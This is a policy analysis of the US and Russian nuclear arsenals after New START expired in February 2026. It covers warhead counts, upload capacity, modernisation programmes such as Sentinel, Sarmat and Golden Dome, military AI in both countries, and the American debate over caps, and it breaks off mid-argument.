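# The United States and Russia: nuclear and military AI competition, and proposals for talks

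## The two arsenals and the end of treaty limits

The United States and Russia hold about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. For half a century, a series of agreements limited the long-range weapons that each could keep ready for use. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and the two governments had not negotiated a replacement. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists paper published a few weeks earlier, pointed out that neither country had been free of such limits since 1972.

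Both countries have meanwhile been bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judge that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Much of the detail is secret, but the software is commonly assumed to do supporting jobs, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and to have no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority.

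Officials and analysts disagree about whether the growth of nuclear arsenals and the competition in military AI reinforce each other, and about what the United States and Russia could usefully agree on. Their arguments rely on a few ideas from Cold War strategy.

### Surviving an attack

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and remain available for retaliation. The United States relies mainly on submarines for this. Its fourteen Ohio-class boats carry about 970 warheads, and those at sea could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every missile silo and bomber base in the country. Kristensen and Korda suggest that keeping such a force secure is perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states modernise their arsenals.

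Counterforce means attacking the other side's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Russia's SS-18, a heavy silo-based missile, can carry up to ten warheads, each aimed at a different target, so one missile could threaten up to ten American silos.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side has reason to strike first in a crisis or to rush to enlarge its arsenal. The design of a force can strengthen or weaken that stability, as the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, shows. The United States took all but one warhead off each of its 400 deployed missiles, so an attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy one and gains no advantage in numbers. If each missile carried three warheads, an attacker could destroy three with one. Knox argues that this would give an adversary an incentive to strike first and American leaders an incentive to launch before the attack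 arrived.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. American silo missiles are the standard example. The silos cannot move, a missile from Russia needs roughly half an hour to reach them, and the United States has arranged its forces so that a president could launch within that time. Unlike a bomber, a missile cannot be recalled after launch. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

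Any such decision would pass through nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The United States and Russia both require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before leaders authorise a response. In practice, a satellite detects the heat of the rockets and a ground radar then tracks them. This requirement is meant to prevent a fault in one system from starting a war.

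### What each side holds

Neither government publishes a full count of its warheads. Nearly everyone uses figures from one small team at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. Two members of that team, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, also write SIPRI's chapter. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table the federation keeps up to date, gives the same 2026 totals as SIPRI, but the shared authorship means that the match is not independent confirmation.

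Two US government figures provide a check on independent estimates of the stockpiles. In 2024 the American government disclosed that it had 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that they had estimated 3,708, about one per cent too low. Russia's stockpile is harder to verify. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads; Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400.

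The estimates sort warheads by how soon a military could use them. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads sit in central depots and need some preparation. Together they make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads are intact but await dismantlement. In January 2026 the United States had 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and 1,342 retired, for a total of 5,042. Russia had 4,400 in its stockpile and 1,020 retired, for a total of 5,420. The stockpiles break down as follows.

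| Weapons carried by | US deployed | US stored | Russia deployed | Russia stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range land missiles | 400 | 400 | 892 | 200 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 925 | 704 | 224 |
| Heavy bombers | 300 | 505 | 200 | 386 |
| Shorter-range systems | about 100 | about 100 | 0 | 1,794 |
| **Stockpile** | **1,770** | **1,930** | **1,796** | **2,604** |

The United States and Russia deploy almost the same number of long-range warheads but base them differently. Nearly three-fifths of America's are on submarines, while half of Russia's are on land. Some of Russia's land-based missiles travel on trucks, which are harder to hit than silos, but Russia still has a larger share of its force than America does in places where an enemy might hope to find it.

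The widest gap is in shorter-range weapons, which New START never covered. Russia has about nine times as many as the United States, all of them apparently in storage. Five years ago the Pentagon predicted a significant increase in these weapons, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that this has not happened so far.

### How New START worked

The 2010 treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The third limit addressed the risk of what Knox calls "break-out", a sudden expansion by a side that had kept spare launchers in reserve. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

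Every warhead on a deployed missile counted towards the 1,550 limit, but a bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. American officials justified the rule in 2010 by saying that bombers are too slow to threaten a surprise attack and that few or none carry nuclear weapons from day to day. The United States has about 300 nuclear weapons at its bomber bases, which counted as 43 under the treaty, one for each deployed bomber. With the 400 warheads in silos and the 970 on submarines, the treaty total comes to 1,413. In its last public declaration, for March 2023, Washington reported 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Independent tallies that include the weapons at bomber bases will always be higher than treaty figures, so comparing the two without adjusting for this can wrongly suggest a violation.

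Caps are of little use if neither side can check them. Satellites can count silos, submarines and aircraft, but they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. The treaty combined several practices to fill that gap. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their deployed forces. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, and the governments kept the record current by notifying each other as weapons moved. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk and report again when it arrived, so that the United States knew where to look with its satellites.

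Inspectors then checked the declarations against the weapons themselves. The treaty allowed 18 short-notice visits a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten of these could be to working missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors checked deployed warheads, missiles and bombers. A joint commission met to settle disputes. The two sides also shared some telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. The State Department (2025) had to assess in its yearly report how useful those exchanges were and whether either side had encrypted its signals.

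By the time the system broke down, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections were the first part of the treaty to stop. Washington and Moscow agreed to pause them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never restarted. The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications for almost three more years. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that he cited British and French nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

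Russia stopped the data exchanges and stayed away from the joint commission. In late March, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported a senior Russian diplomat's statement that Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Moscow then clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension unlawful. According to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, Washington responded by withholding its own treaty data and refusing Russian inspectors entry to American bases.

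Russia still promised to stay within the numerical caps, and American intelligence continued to monitor whether it did. The State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but it was less sure about small changes, which are harder to see from outside. Its report on 2024, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes, found that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit for long stretches of that year and might at times have gone slightly over it.

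Outside estimates cannot resolve the doubt. SIPRI's table lists 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 46 over the old cap, even without counting bombers, but that gap is well within the error of estimates based on satellite photographs, official statements and assumptions about how many warheads a typical missile carries.

Russia also lost information about American forces, though probably less than the United States lost about Russian ones, because the United States publishes budgets, plans and congressional testimony about its nuclear weapons in more detail than any other nuclear state. But Moscow could no longer send inspectors to a submarine base to check that the published account was true.

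In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the caps for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his administration let the treaty lapse and said it wanted a broader agreement that included China. After the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would respect the limits as long as Washington did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, but this is a statement of intent with no inspections or data to support it. Nine months after the expiry, the two countries were still not negotiating. Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no plans for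 arms-control talks.

### How fast the numbers could rise

Both countries could exceed the old limits without building anything, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they have room for and the spare warheads are in storage. Putting them back is called upload. For long-range weapons, the "stored" columns in the table above therefore also give a rough maximum for what each side could add.

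Knox estimates that the United States could increase its deployed long-range warheads from about 1,670 to 3,500. The air force could add about 480 bomber weapons within weeks, because it would only have to truck them from a depot in New Mexico to the bomber bases. Each submarine missile can carry eight warheads and now carries four or five. The navy could load roughly 950 more in about six months, depending on when boats return to port. Adding about 400 warheads to land missiles would take several years because of a shortage of crews and facilities. Only half of the 400 land missiles can carry more than one warhead.

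For Russia she expects the same order and much the same timing, with smaller numbers: 386 more warheads on bombers, 352 on submarines and 376 on land missiles, for a total of 1,114. She used figures for 2025. Estimates for January 2026 put Russia's long-range reserve at only 810 warheads. The drop of about 300 in a year probably reflects changes in analysts' assumptions more than changes in Russia's arsenal, which suggests how uncertain outside estimates are. On the newer figures, Russia could increase its deployed force by about 45 per cent, while the United States could more than double its own.

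These are upper limits. A country that loaded every spare warhead would have none left to replace a type that proved faulty, which is one reason the United States keeps a reserve.

The American advantage in stored warheads has not reassured everyone. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, told a Senate committee early in 2026 that Russia could "sprint ahead" if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began to upload, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The number of stored warheads does not by itself support her warning. She would be right only if Russia can load warheads faster than Knox assumes or make more of them. There is some evidence that it can make more. An American intelligence chief said in 2019 that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year, and some analysts put its upload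 potential thousands higher than the usual estimates, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity. The United States has a legal target of producing 80 new plutonium cores a year by 2030 and will not meet it. The larger American reserve would matter most in the first year or two of an unrestrained build-up, and production capacity would matter most after that.

Kristensen and Korda found that the United States had not deployed its reserve warheads by the end of 2025, but they thought that the treaty's expiry might change this. On 3 March 2026 the air force test-launched a Minuteman III from California with two warheads aboard, according to trade press coverage relayed in *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a bulletin from the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The missiles in the silos kept their single warheads. Adding warheads to the silo-based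 missiles would damage strategic stability more than adding them elsewhere, because it would put more warheads in the places that an attacker can most easily find.

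## What each country is building: nuclear forces and military AI

Loading stored warheads is the quickest way for either country to enlarge its deployed force. Both are also building new weapons, and began doing so while New START was still in force. The main programmes stood as follows in late 2026.

| Programme | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Sentinel | Silo-based missile to replace the Minuteman III | In development; first flight due in 2027 |
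| Columbia | Missile submarine to replace the Ohio class | First boat under construction |
| Nuclear sea-launched cruise missile | Shorter-range weapon for attack submarines | In development |
| Golden Dome | National missile defence | Older defences in service; space interceptors in ground tests |
| **Russia** | | |
| Sarmat | Heavy silo-based missile to replace the SS-18 | Two successful test flights; possibly loaded in one silo |
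| Oreshnik | Intermediate-range missile | In service in small numbers |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | In testing |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | In testing |

### American nuclear forces

The Minuteman III has been in its silos since 1970. The air force had hoped to put its replacement, Sentinel, into the same silos and reuse much of the equipment around them, but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. It now plans to dig 450 new silos across three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Up to 120 of them could be on land the air force does not yet own, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The air force keeps missiles in only 400 of its 450 existing silos, so replacing every silo would leave room for 50 more missiles, which no treaty now prohibits.

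Sentinel has become expensive more because of construction than because of the missile itself. Costs rose so much in early 2024 that the law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and review the whole programme. That July the Pentagon put the price at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above its 2020 estimate. It decided to continue the programme but withdrew its formal approval to enter full development. Losey (2026) reported in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the air force expected a new decision by the end of 2026. The air force had still not produced new cost figures when Aviation Week published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. By September engineers had stacked a complete but inert missile, and Stassis (2026) wrote in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*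 that the parts were on schedule for a first flight in 2027.

The Columbia submarine matters more to the American second-strike force. Twelve boats with 16 missile tubes each, 192 in total, will replace fourteen Ohio-class boats with 20 usable tubes each. At eight warheads per missile, the new fleet could carry 1,536 warheads, fewer than the old fleet could but many more than the 970 now deployed. The navy estimated in 2024 that the twelve boats would cost about $126 billion. It originally expected the first boat in October 2027 but has since forecast a delay of a year or more. Meanwhile, it has to keep the oldest Ohio boats safe to operate for longer than planned.

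Sentinel and Columbia replace weapons the United States already has. The nuclear sea-launched cruise missile would restore a type the navy removed from its ships and submarines in the early 1990s. The first Trump administration proposed the new missile in 2018. The Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress refused and required by law that it enter service by 2034. A budget act in July 2025 added $2 billion to speed up the work. The missile would go on attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons today. It would slightly narrow Russia's large lead in shorter-range weapons.

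The Pentagon is also replacing much of its nuclear command and control. The work includes new satellites to detect missile launches, aircraft to relay orders to submarines, and an airborne command post from which a president could direct a war if an attack destroyed the centres on the ground. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated that this modernisation would cost $79 billion from 2025 to 2034. It expected American nuclear forces as a whole to cost $946 billion over the same period, a quarter more than its estimate two years earlier for 2023 to 2032.

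### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national defence against missiles of every kind, including those of "peer" adversaries, which in practice means Russia and China. The programme is starting with a more limited goal. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs it, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reported. This means a surprise strike on the country's leaders, or an attack by a state such as North Korea, which has far fewer missiles than Russia. Guetlein plans to connect existing sensors and interceptors to defend against these threats by 2028. A second stage, due in 2035, would rely on directed-energy weapons and other technology that is not ready yet.

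Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The two estimates cover different systems. The CBO priced everything in Trump's order because, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) explained, the administration had not published a design. Guetlein has said that outsiders do not understand his plans, but the Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings on them.

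Interceptors in space account for most of the CBO's total. They would have to reach a missile within three to five minutes of launch, while its engines are still burning, so they need to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up. At that height each satellite passes quickly over any launch site, and only a few are close enough to act at any moment. The CBO therefore assumed 7,800 of them, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. Thin air at that altitude also drags satellites down within about five years, so about a fifth would need replacing each year. At $22 million each, the first set would cost some $170 billion and the replacements about $35 billion a year, which over twenty years would add up to much more than the cost of the original fleet.

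The CBO judges that even this larger system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack. A weaker shield might still matter against the few missiles a country had left after being struck.

The programme has not yet flown a space interceptor. In August 2026 twelve contractors passed the first of four stages in a prize competition. That stage involved ground tests of spacecraft engines and of the data links between sensors and interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that passes the next stage will receive $126 million, and the first to pass will receive another $40 million. The Space Force expects to award $3.2 billion in prizes in total.

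Congress may not pay for the later work on Golden Dome. It approved $24 billion for missile defence in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space interceptors. Trump then asked for $18 billion more for Golden Dome through a bill that Republicans would have to pass on their own, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that the money was unlikely to come. Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reported that Guetlein had already warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority. Moscow has to plan for the shield that Trump ordered, but the part that is funded and due soon is much closer to an upgrade of existing defences.

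### Russian nuclear forces

Russia is near the end of a long effort to replace its Soviet-era nuclear weapons, and the last part is going badly. The SS-18 missile, which Russia calls the Voyevoda, was built in Ukraine, and its makers stopped doing business with Russian customers after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russian engineers had to develop a successor, Sarmat, almost from scratch, and they missed their 2018 target for putting it into service.

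Sarmat first flew successfully in April 2022. Several failures followed, including one in 2024 that destroyed the test silo at Plesetsk in northern Russia and another in November 2025 at Dombarovsky, a missile base in the south. Starchak (2026) describes the November 2025 failure, among others, in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The second successful flight was on 12 May 2026. Kristensen and Korda place that launch at Plesetsk, while later analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research organisation, places it at Dombarovsky. Dombarovsky seems more likely, since Russia had apparently moved the tests there after losing the silo.

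On the day of the May test, the commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin that the first Sarmat regiment would be on duty at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year, according to the state news agency TASS (2026). A satellite photograph taken on 6 June suggests that Russia is keeping to that date. It shows a loading vehicle beside a silo at Uzhur with its platform raised and empty, as if it had just lowered a missile section. A crane of a kind Russian crews have used to install warheads stands nearby. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that the IISS concluded the silo may now hold a Sarmat, although no image shows the missile itself. If it does, Russia may have broken with its practice of waiting for three successful flights first. Analysts know of only two, though photographs from October suggest that crews at Dombarovsky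 had carried out another test or were preparing one.

Loading one silo with a Sarmat would not change much. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table of Russian weapons by type, lists 40 SS-18s with ten warheads each and estimates that Sarmat will carry the same number, though Russian officials have claimed up to 15. Starchak thinks Russia will end up with fewer Sarmats than it has SS-18s, and that deploying even thirty could take ten years. Thirty Sarmats with ten warheads each would carry 300 warheads, compared with the 400 that the SS-18s can carry now. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* likewise treats Sarmat as a way for Russia to keep threatening American silos, but with a useful improvement in the form of a shorter engine burn, which would leave space interceptors less time to reach it.

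Russia's Oreshnik missile poses a new kind of threat, more to Europe than to the United States. With a range of up to 5,000 kilometres, it can reach any European capital. A 1987 treaty banned land-based missiles of this range until it collapsed in 2019. Russia fired Oreshnik at Ukraine with conventional warheads in November 2024 and again in January 2026, and Putin says it has been on duty since 2025. The force is small. Russia's top general announced the first brigade in December 2025, with several launchers at a test range near the Caspian Sea. When Belarus displayed its own Oreshnik system the same month, it showed no launchers. The factory that builds the missile is still adding workshops and trying to reduce the number of defective parts.

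Burevestnik and Poseidon both use small nuclear reactors for propulsion. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, and its reactor could let it fly for many hours and approach the United States from a direction that American radars do not cover. Poseidon is a very large torpedo that could cross an ocean to attack a coastal city. Defences built to stop ballistic missiles would do little against either weapon, and Putin presented both in 2018, along with Sarmat, as answers to American missile defence.

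Russia announced successful tests of both Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025 and said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. In August 2026 the two aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests arrived at an Arctic airfield near the launch site. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) cites an analyst who said that another flight might be coming. The dates for putting the weapons into service keep slipping. Putin said in early 2024 that testing was nearly complete. At the end of 2025 he said that engineers would go on perfecting the weapons, and in May 2026 he said the work was in its "final stages", as translated in OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). Russia plans four submarines to carry Poseidon. It launched one, the Khabarovsk, in November 2025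 after eleven years of construction, and Starchak expects its torpedoes to take several more years.

The rest of the Russian force is also improving slowly. A Borei-class missile submarine now takes seven years to build, compared with five years two decades ago, because the shipyard cannot replace imported parts. The Kazan factory finishes about one and a half new bombers a year. The Defence Ministry's figure for the share of modern weapons in the nuclear force fell from 95 per cent to 92 per cent in 2025. Starchak attributes the drop to the Ukrainian drone attack of 1 June, which destroyed several bombers on the ground and probably forced the air force to bring retired ones back.

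Russia may also be working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit against satellites. American officials disclosed the suspected project in 2024. A satellite that analysts link to the project appeared to be spinning out of control in April 2025, and Kristensen and Korda think the satellite may no longer work. Such a weapon would be illegal under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

### Military AI in the United States

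Military AI is harder to count than missiles because most of it is software running on equipment that armed forces already own. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that American, Russian and Chinese forces are racing to bring AI into conventional and nuclear command. It names no specific AI programme for nuclear command, and the governments have published little about any. Conventional programmes are much better documented.

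The best known is Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The current version, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage, radar and other reports on one map. It marks possible targets and can send those an officer approves to a unit with a weapon in range. Maven is a decision-support system, which means the software sorts information and suggests targets, but a person decides. American forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion.

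Researchers at Georgetown University studied one army corps that had practised with Maven for several years. They reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result came from exercises, in which radios are not jammed and command posts are not attacked, so it is better evidence of how much labour the software can save than of how well it would work in a war against Russia.

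Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to spread such tools much more widely. It directs the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon, to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects with short deadlines. One is to develop software agents that help run a battle, from planning a campaign to striking targets. Another has combat units experiment with swarms of drones. A third gives staff throughout the department access to commercial language models, through a service the department opened in December 2025. The strategy also calls for new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. This target is demanding because the department has often taken years to buy software, and it leaves testers little time to find faults.

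Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces, has taken a narrower approach. General Anthony Cotton, its commander until late 2025, said that AI could gather and sort information to give leaders more time to think, but must never make the decision for them. He supported using it in the modernised command network on those terms. Congress wrote a similar principle into law in December 2024, stating that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Neither statement specifies how much a system may filter or rank information before a person sees the result.

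### Military AI in Russia

Russia has learned most of what it knows about military AI from the war in Ukraine. Both armies fly huge numbers of small drones and jam the radio links of the other side's drones. A drone that loses its link in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Russian units have used two solutions. One is to put a small computer on the drone, with software that steers it the rest of the way after the pilot chooses a target on the screen. The other is to control the drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, which can't be jammed and needs no AI.

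In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and choose targets without an operator. The drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Its Chinese-made computer used a processor from the American company Nvidia. The evidence for these parts is good because Ukraine recovered the wreckage, but how well the V2U can tell a tank from a tractor is much less certain. Most Russian drones still depend on a pilot.

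Much of this began outside the Defence Ministry, according to Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA. Volunteers and small firms sent equipment to units they knew and changed it when soldiers complained. The ministry has since tried to take charge. In 2024 it created Rubicon, a centre that trains drone crews, tests new equipment and sends its own teams to important parts of the front. In November 2025 an officer announced that Russia had formed a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Putin said the army had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Nobody outside Russia can verify that figure, but it fits the scale of drone use at the front.

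Russia also uses software to shorten the time between seeing a target and shelling it. Its units share drone video and map coordinates with artillery through several applications, some of them made by volunteers. The ministry has also been testing Svod, a system meant to combine satellite, drone and other reports for commanders. Svod is roughly similar in purpose to Maven, but it is at a much earlier stage than Maven, which has been used across the American armed forces for years.

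Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024, and its Defence Ministry set up an AI department in 2022. Putin has asked for wide use of AI in the weapons programme for 2027 to 2036. But Moscow has published little about AI in its nuclear forces. Those forces used automation long before modern AI, most famously in Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. Russia has also had three Sirena-M missiles, which carry command equipment instead of a warhead, in silos since 2022.

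### How the two compare

Russia has far less computing power than the United States. In the November 2025 edition of the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, El Capitan, which belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is more than eighty times as fast as Russia's top entry, which belongs to the internet company Yandex. Entry is voluntary, and the largest American AI data centres are not on the list, so the real gap is probably wider.

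Chips are the main reason. Russian factories make only processors that are many generations old. Before 2022, Russian firms had their more advanced designs made in Taiwan, but sanctions ended that. Smugglers and intermediaries can still supply the small processors that go into drones, as the V2U shows. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of much larger chips in one place, along with the maker's support, and that many chips are hard to buy unnoticed. Sanctions therefore limit Russia's large models far more than its drones.

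Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex both build capable Russian-language models, but these do not compete with the best American ones. T-Bank, another large Russian lender, built its model on one released by the Chinese company Alibaba. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024 and none from Russia. This gap matters less in practice because a Russian army laboratory can adapt a Chinese model that anyone may download for planning or intelligence work, without training its own.

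Russia is also short of money and specialists. The war takes a large share of the state budget, and the central bank kept its main interest rate at 21 per cent from October 2024 until June 2025, which made borrowing to build a data centre very expensive. The digital minister said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 computer specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year, but that most still worked for Russian companies from abroad. A military laboratory cannot employ people abroad for secret work.

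Russia has battlefield experience that the United States lacks. Its forces have spent years operating hundreds of thousands of drones against an enemy that constantly jams them and changes its methods within weeks. The United States has used AI to find targets in real operations, but it has not fought an opponent with comparable jamming and drone production. In late 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to spend about $1 billion on several hundred thousand cheap attack drones over roughly two years. Russia received several times as many drones in 2024 alone, by Putin's figure.

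Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain more from working a technology into their training and routines than from inventing it, and that this integration is slow. By that measure, Russia is in a stronger position than one would expect from its chips and AI models, at least in the kind of war it is fighting now. Its wartime experience would help less in nuclear command. Drone crews learn from thousands of attacks a day and soon find out when the software is wrong, but no country has a record of real nuclear attacks that it could use to train a warning system.

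## The American debate: cap the arsenals now, or build up and bring in China

As New START neared expiration, the United States had to decide whether to accept Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year. Some American analysts wanted to accept at once and negotiate a fuller agreement afterwards. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress thought that limits on only the United States and Russia would leave the United States with too few weapons to face Russia and China together.

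### Cap first, negotiate afterwards

Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. In 2022 and 2023, well before Putin offered one, the group suggested a simple mutual promise to keep to New START's limits. The aim was to hold the numbers steady while a successor treaty was negotiated. New START took about 18 months to negotiate, and Kimball told Zubenko (2026) that he expects a successor to take longer, in *A New Strategic Reality*, an interview for the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation.

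Kimball thinks the United States would lose little by making the promise because its force is already more than large enough. In *On Nuclear Disarmament*, Kimball (2026) argues that extra American warheads would not change how Putin or Xi weighs the risks of a future war. Devyatkin (2026) adds that the United States can replace its ageing weapons without exceeding the caps, in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. The planned force would fit within them. Four hundred Sentinels and the 192 missiles of the Columbia fleet would leave room for 108 bombers under the old limit of 700, and the United States now has 43 that would count. With one warhead on each Sentinel, the navy could still put five on every submarine missile, about as many as it does today.

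Kimball expected that, without a cap, both countries would start loading stored warheads, enlarging their deployed forces for the first time in more than 35 years. Neither would gain much, since the other could do the same. The US Navy had closed four launch tubes on each Ohio-class submarine to comply with New START, but Liang (2026) reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that Congress had already funded work to reopen tubes. Reopening all of them on fourteen boats would make room for 56 more missiles, which could carry roughly 220 to 280 warheads at today's loading. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on the Minuteman III.

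Kimball also worries that planners who cannot confirm what the other side has will prepare for the most it could have. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellites later showed that it was behind. The comparison is a good argument for inspections, but Putin's offer did not include any, so the cap would have left American planners with much of the same uncertainty.

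Devyatkin makes a more political case, citing a January 2026 poll, published by NTI, in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits. Among Trump voters, 85 per cent thought he should accept Putin's offer. Devyatkin also expects an unlimited arms race to push Russia and China into closer nuclear cooperation, perhaps including shared early warning or coordinated targeting. But the two countries also drew closer while the treaty's caps were in force, so those years give his prediction little support.

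He argues less convincingly that Russia would win a race because it makes more ammunition, rockets and tanks than the NATO countries. Shells and tanks have little in common with nuclear missiles, and Russia's trouble with Sarmat suggests that its missile industry is doing less well.

Critics of a cap reply that Russia cheats. The United States has formally accused it of violating nine arms control agreements or commitments since Putin came to power. Devyatkin accepts that the record is bad but points out that Russia broadly kept to New START's numerical limits even after it stopped inspections. He thinks imperfect limits are better than none. He also concedes that extending the limits before the war in Ukraine ends would be politically difficult and might be unwise, whereas Kimball wanted immediate agreement.

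After the treaty expired, Kimball widened his proposal. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he called on the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to promise not to add warheads to them. Washington and Moscow would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. He had earlier put the number of long-range launchers at just under 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 100 for Britain and France together.

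Satellites could verify a freeze on launchers, but the promise not to add warheads would depend on trust or new inspections. China could also fill its empty silos without breaking the freeze, which is what worries supporters of a buildup.

### Two rivals at once

Trump objected more to a deal that excluded China than to limits themselves. "If it expires, it expires," he said of New START in January 2026, and promised a better agreement with more countries. After the treaty expired, his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that any arrangement that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that the treaty's expiry had ended an era of "unilateral restraint" by the United States, according to *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests* (Isachenkov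 and Keaten, 2026).

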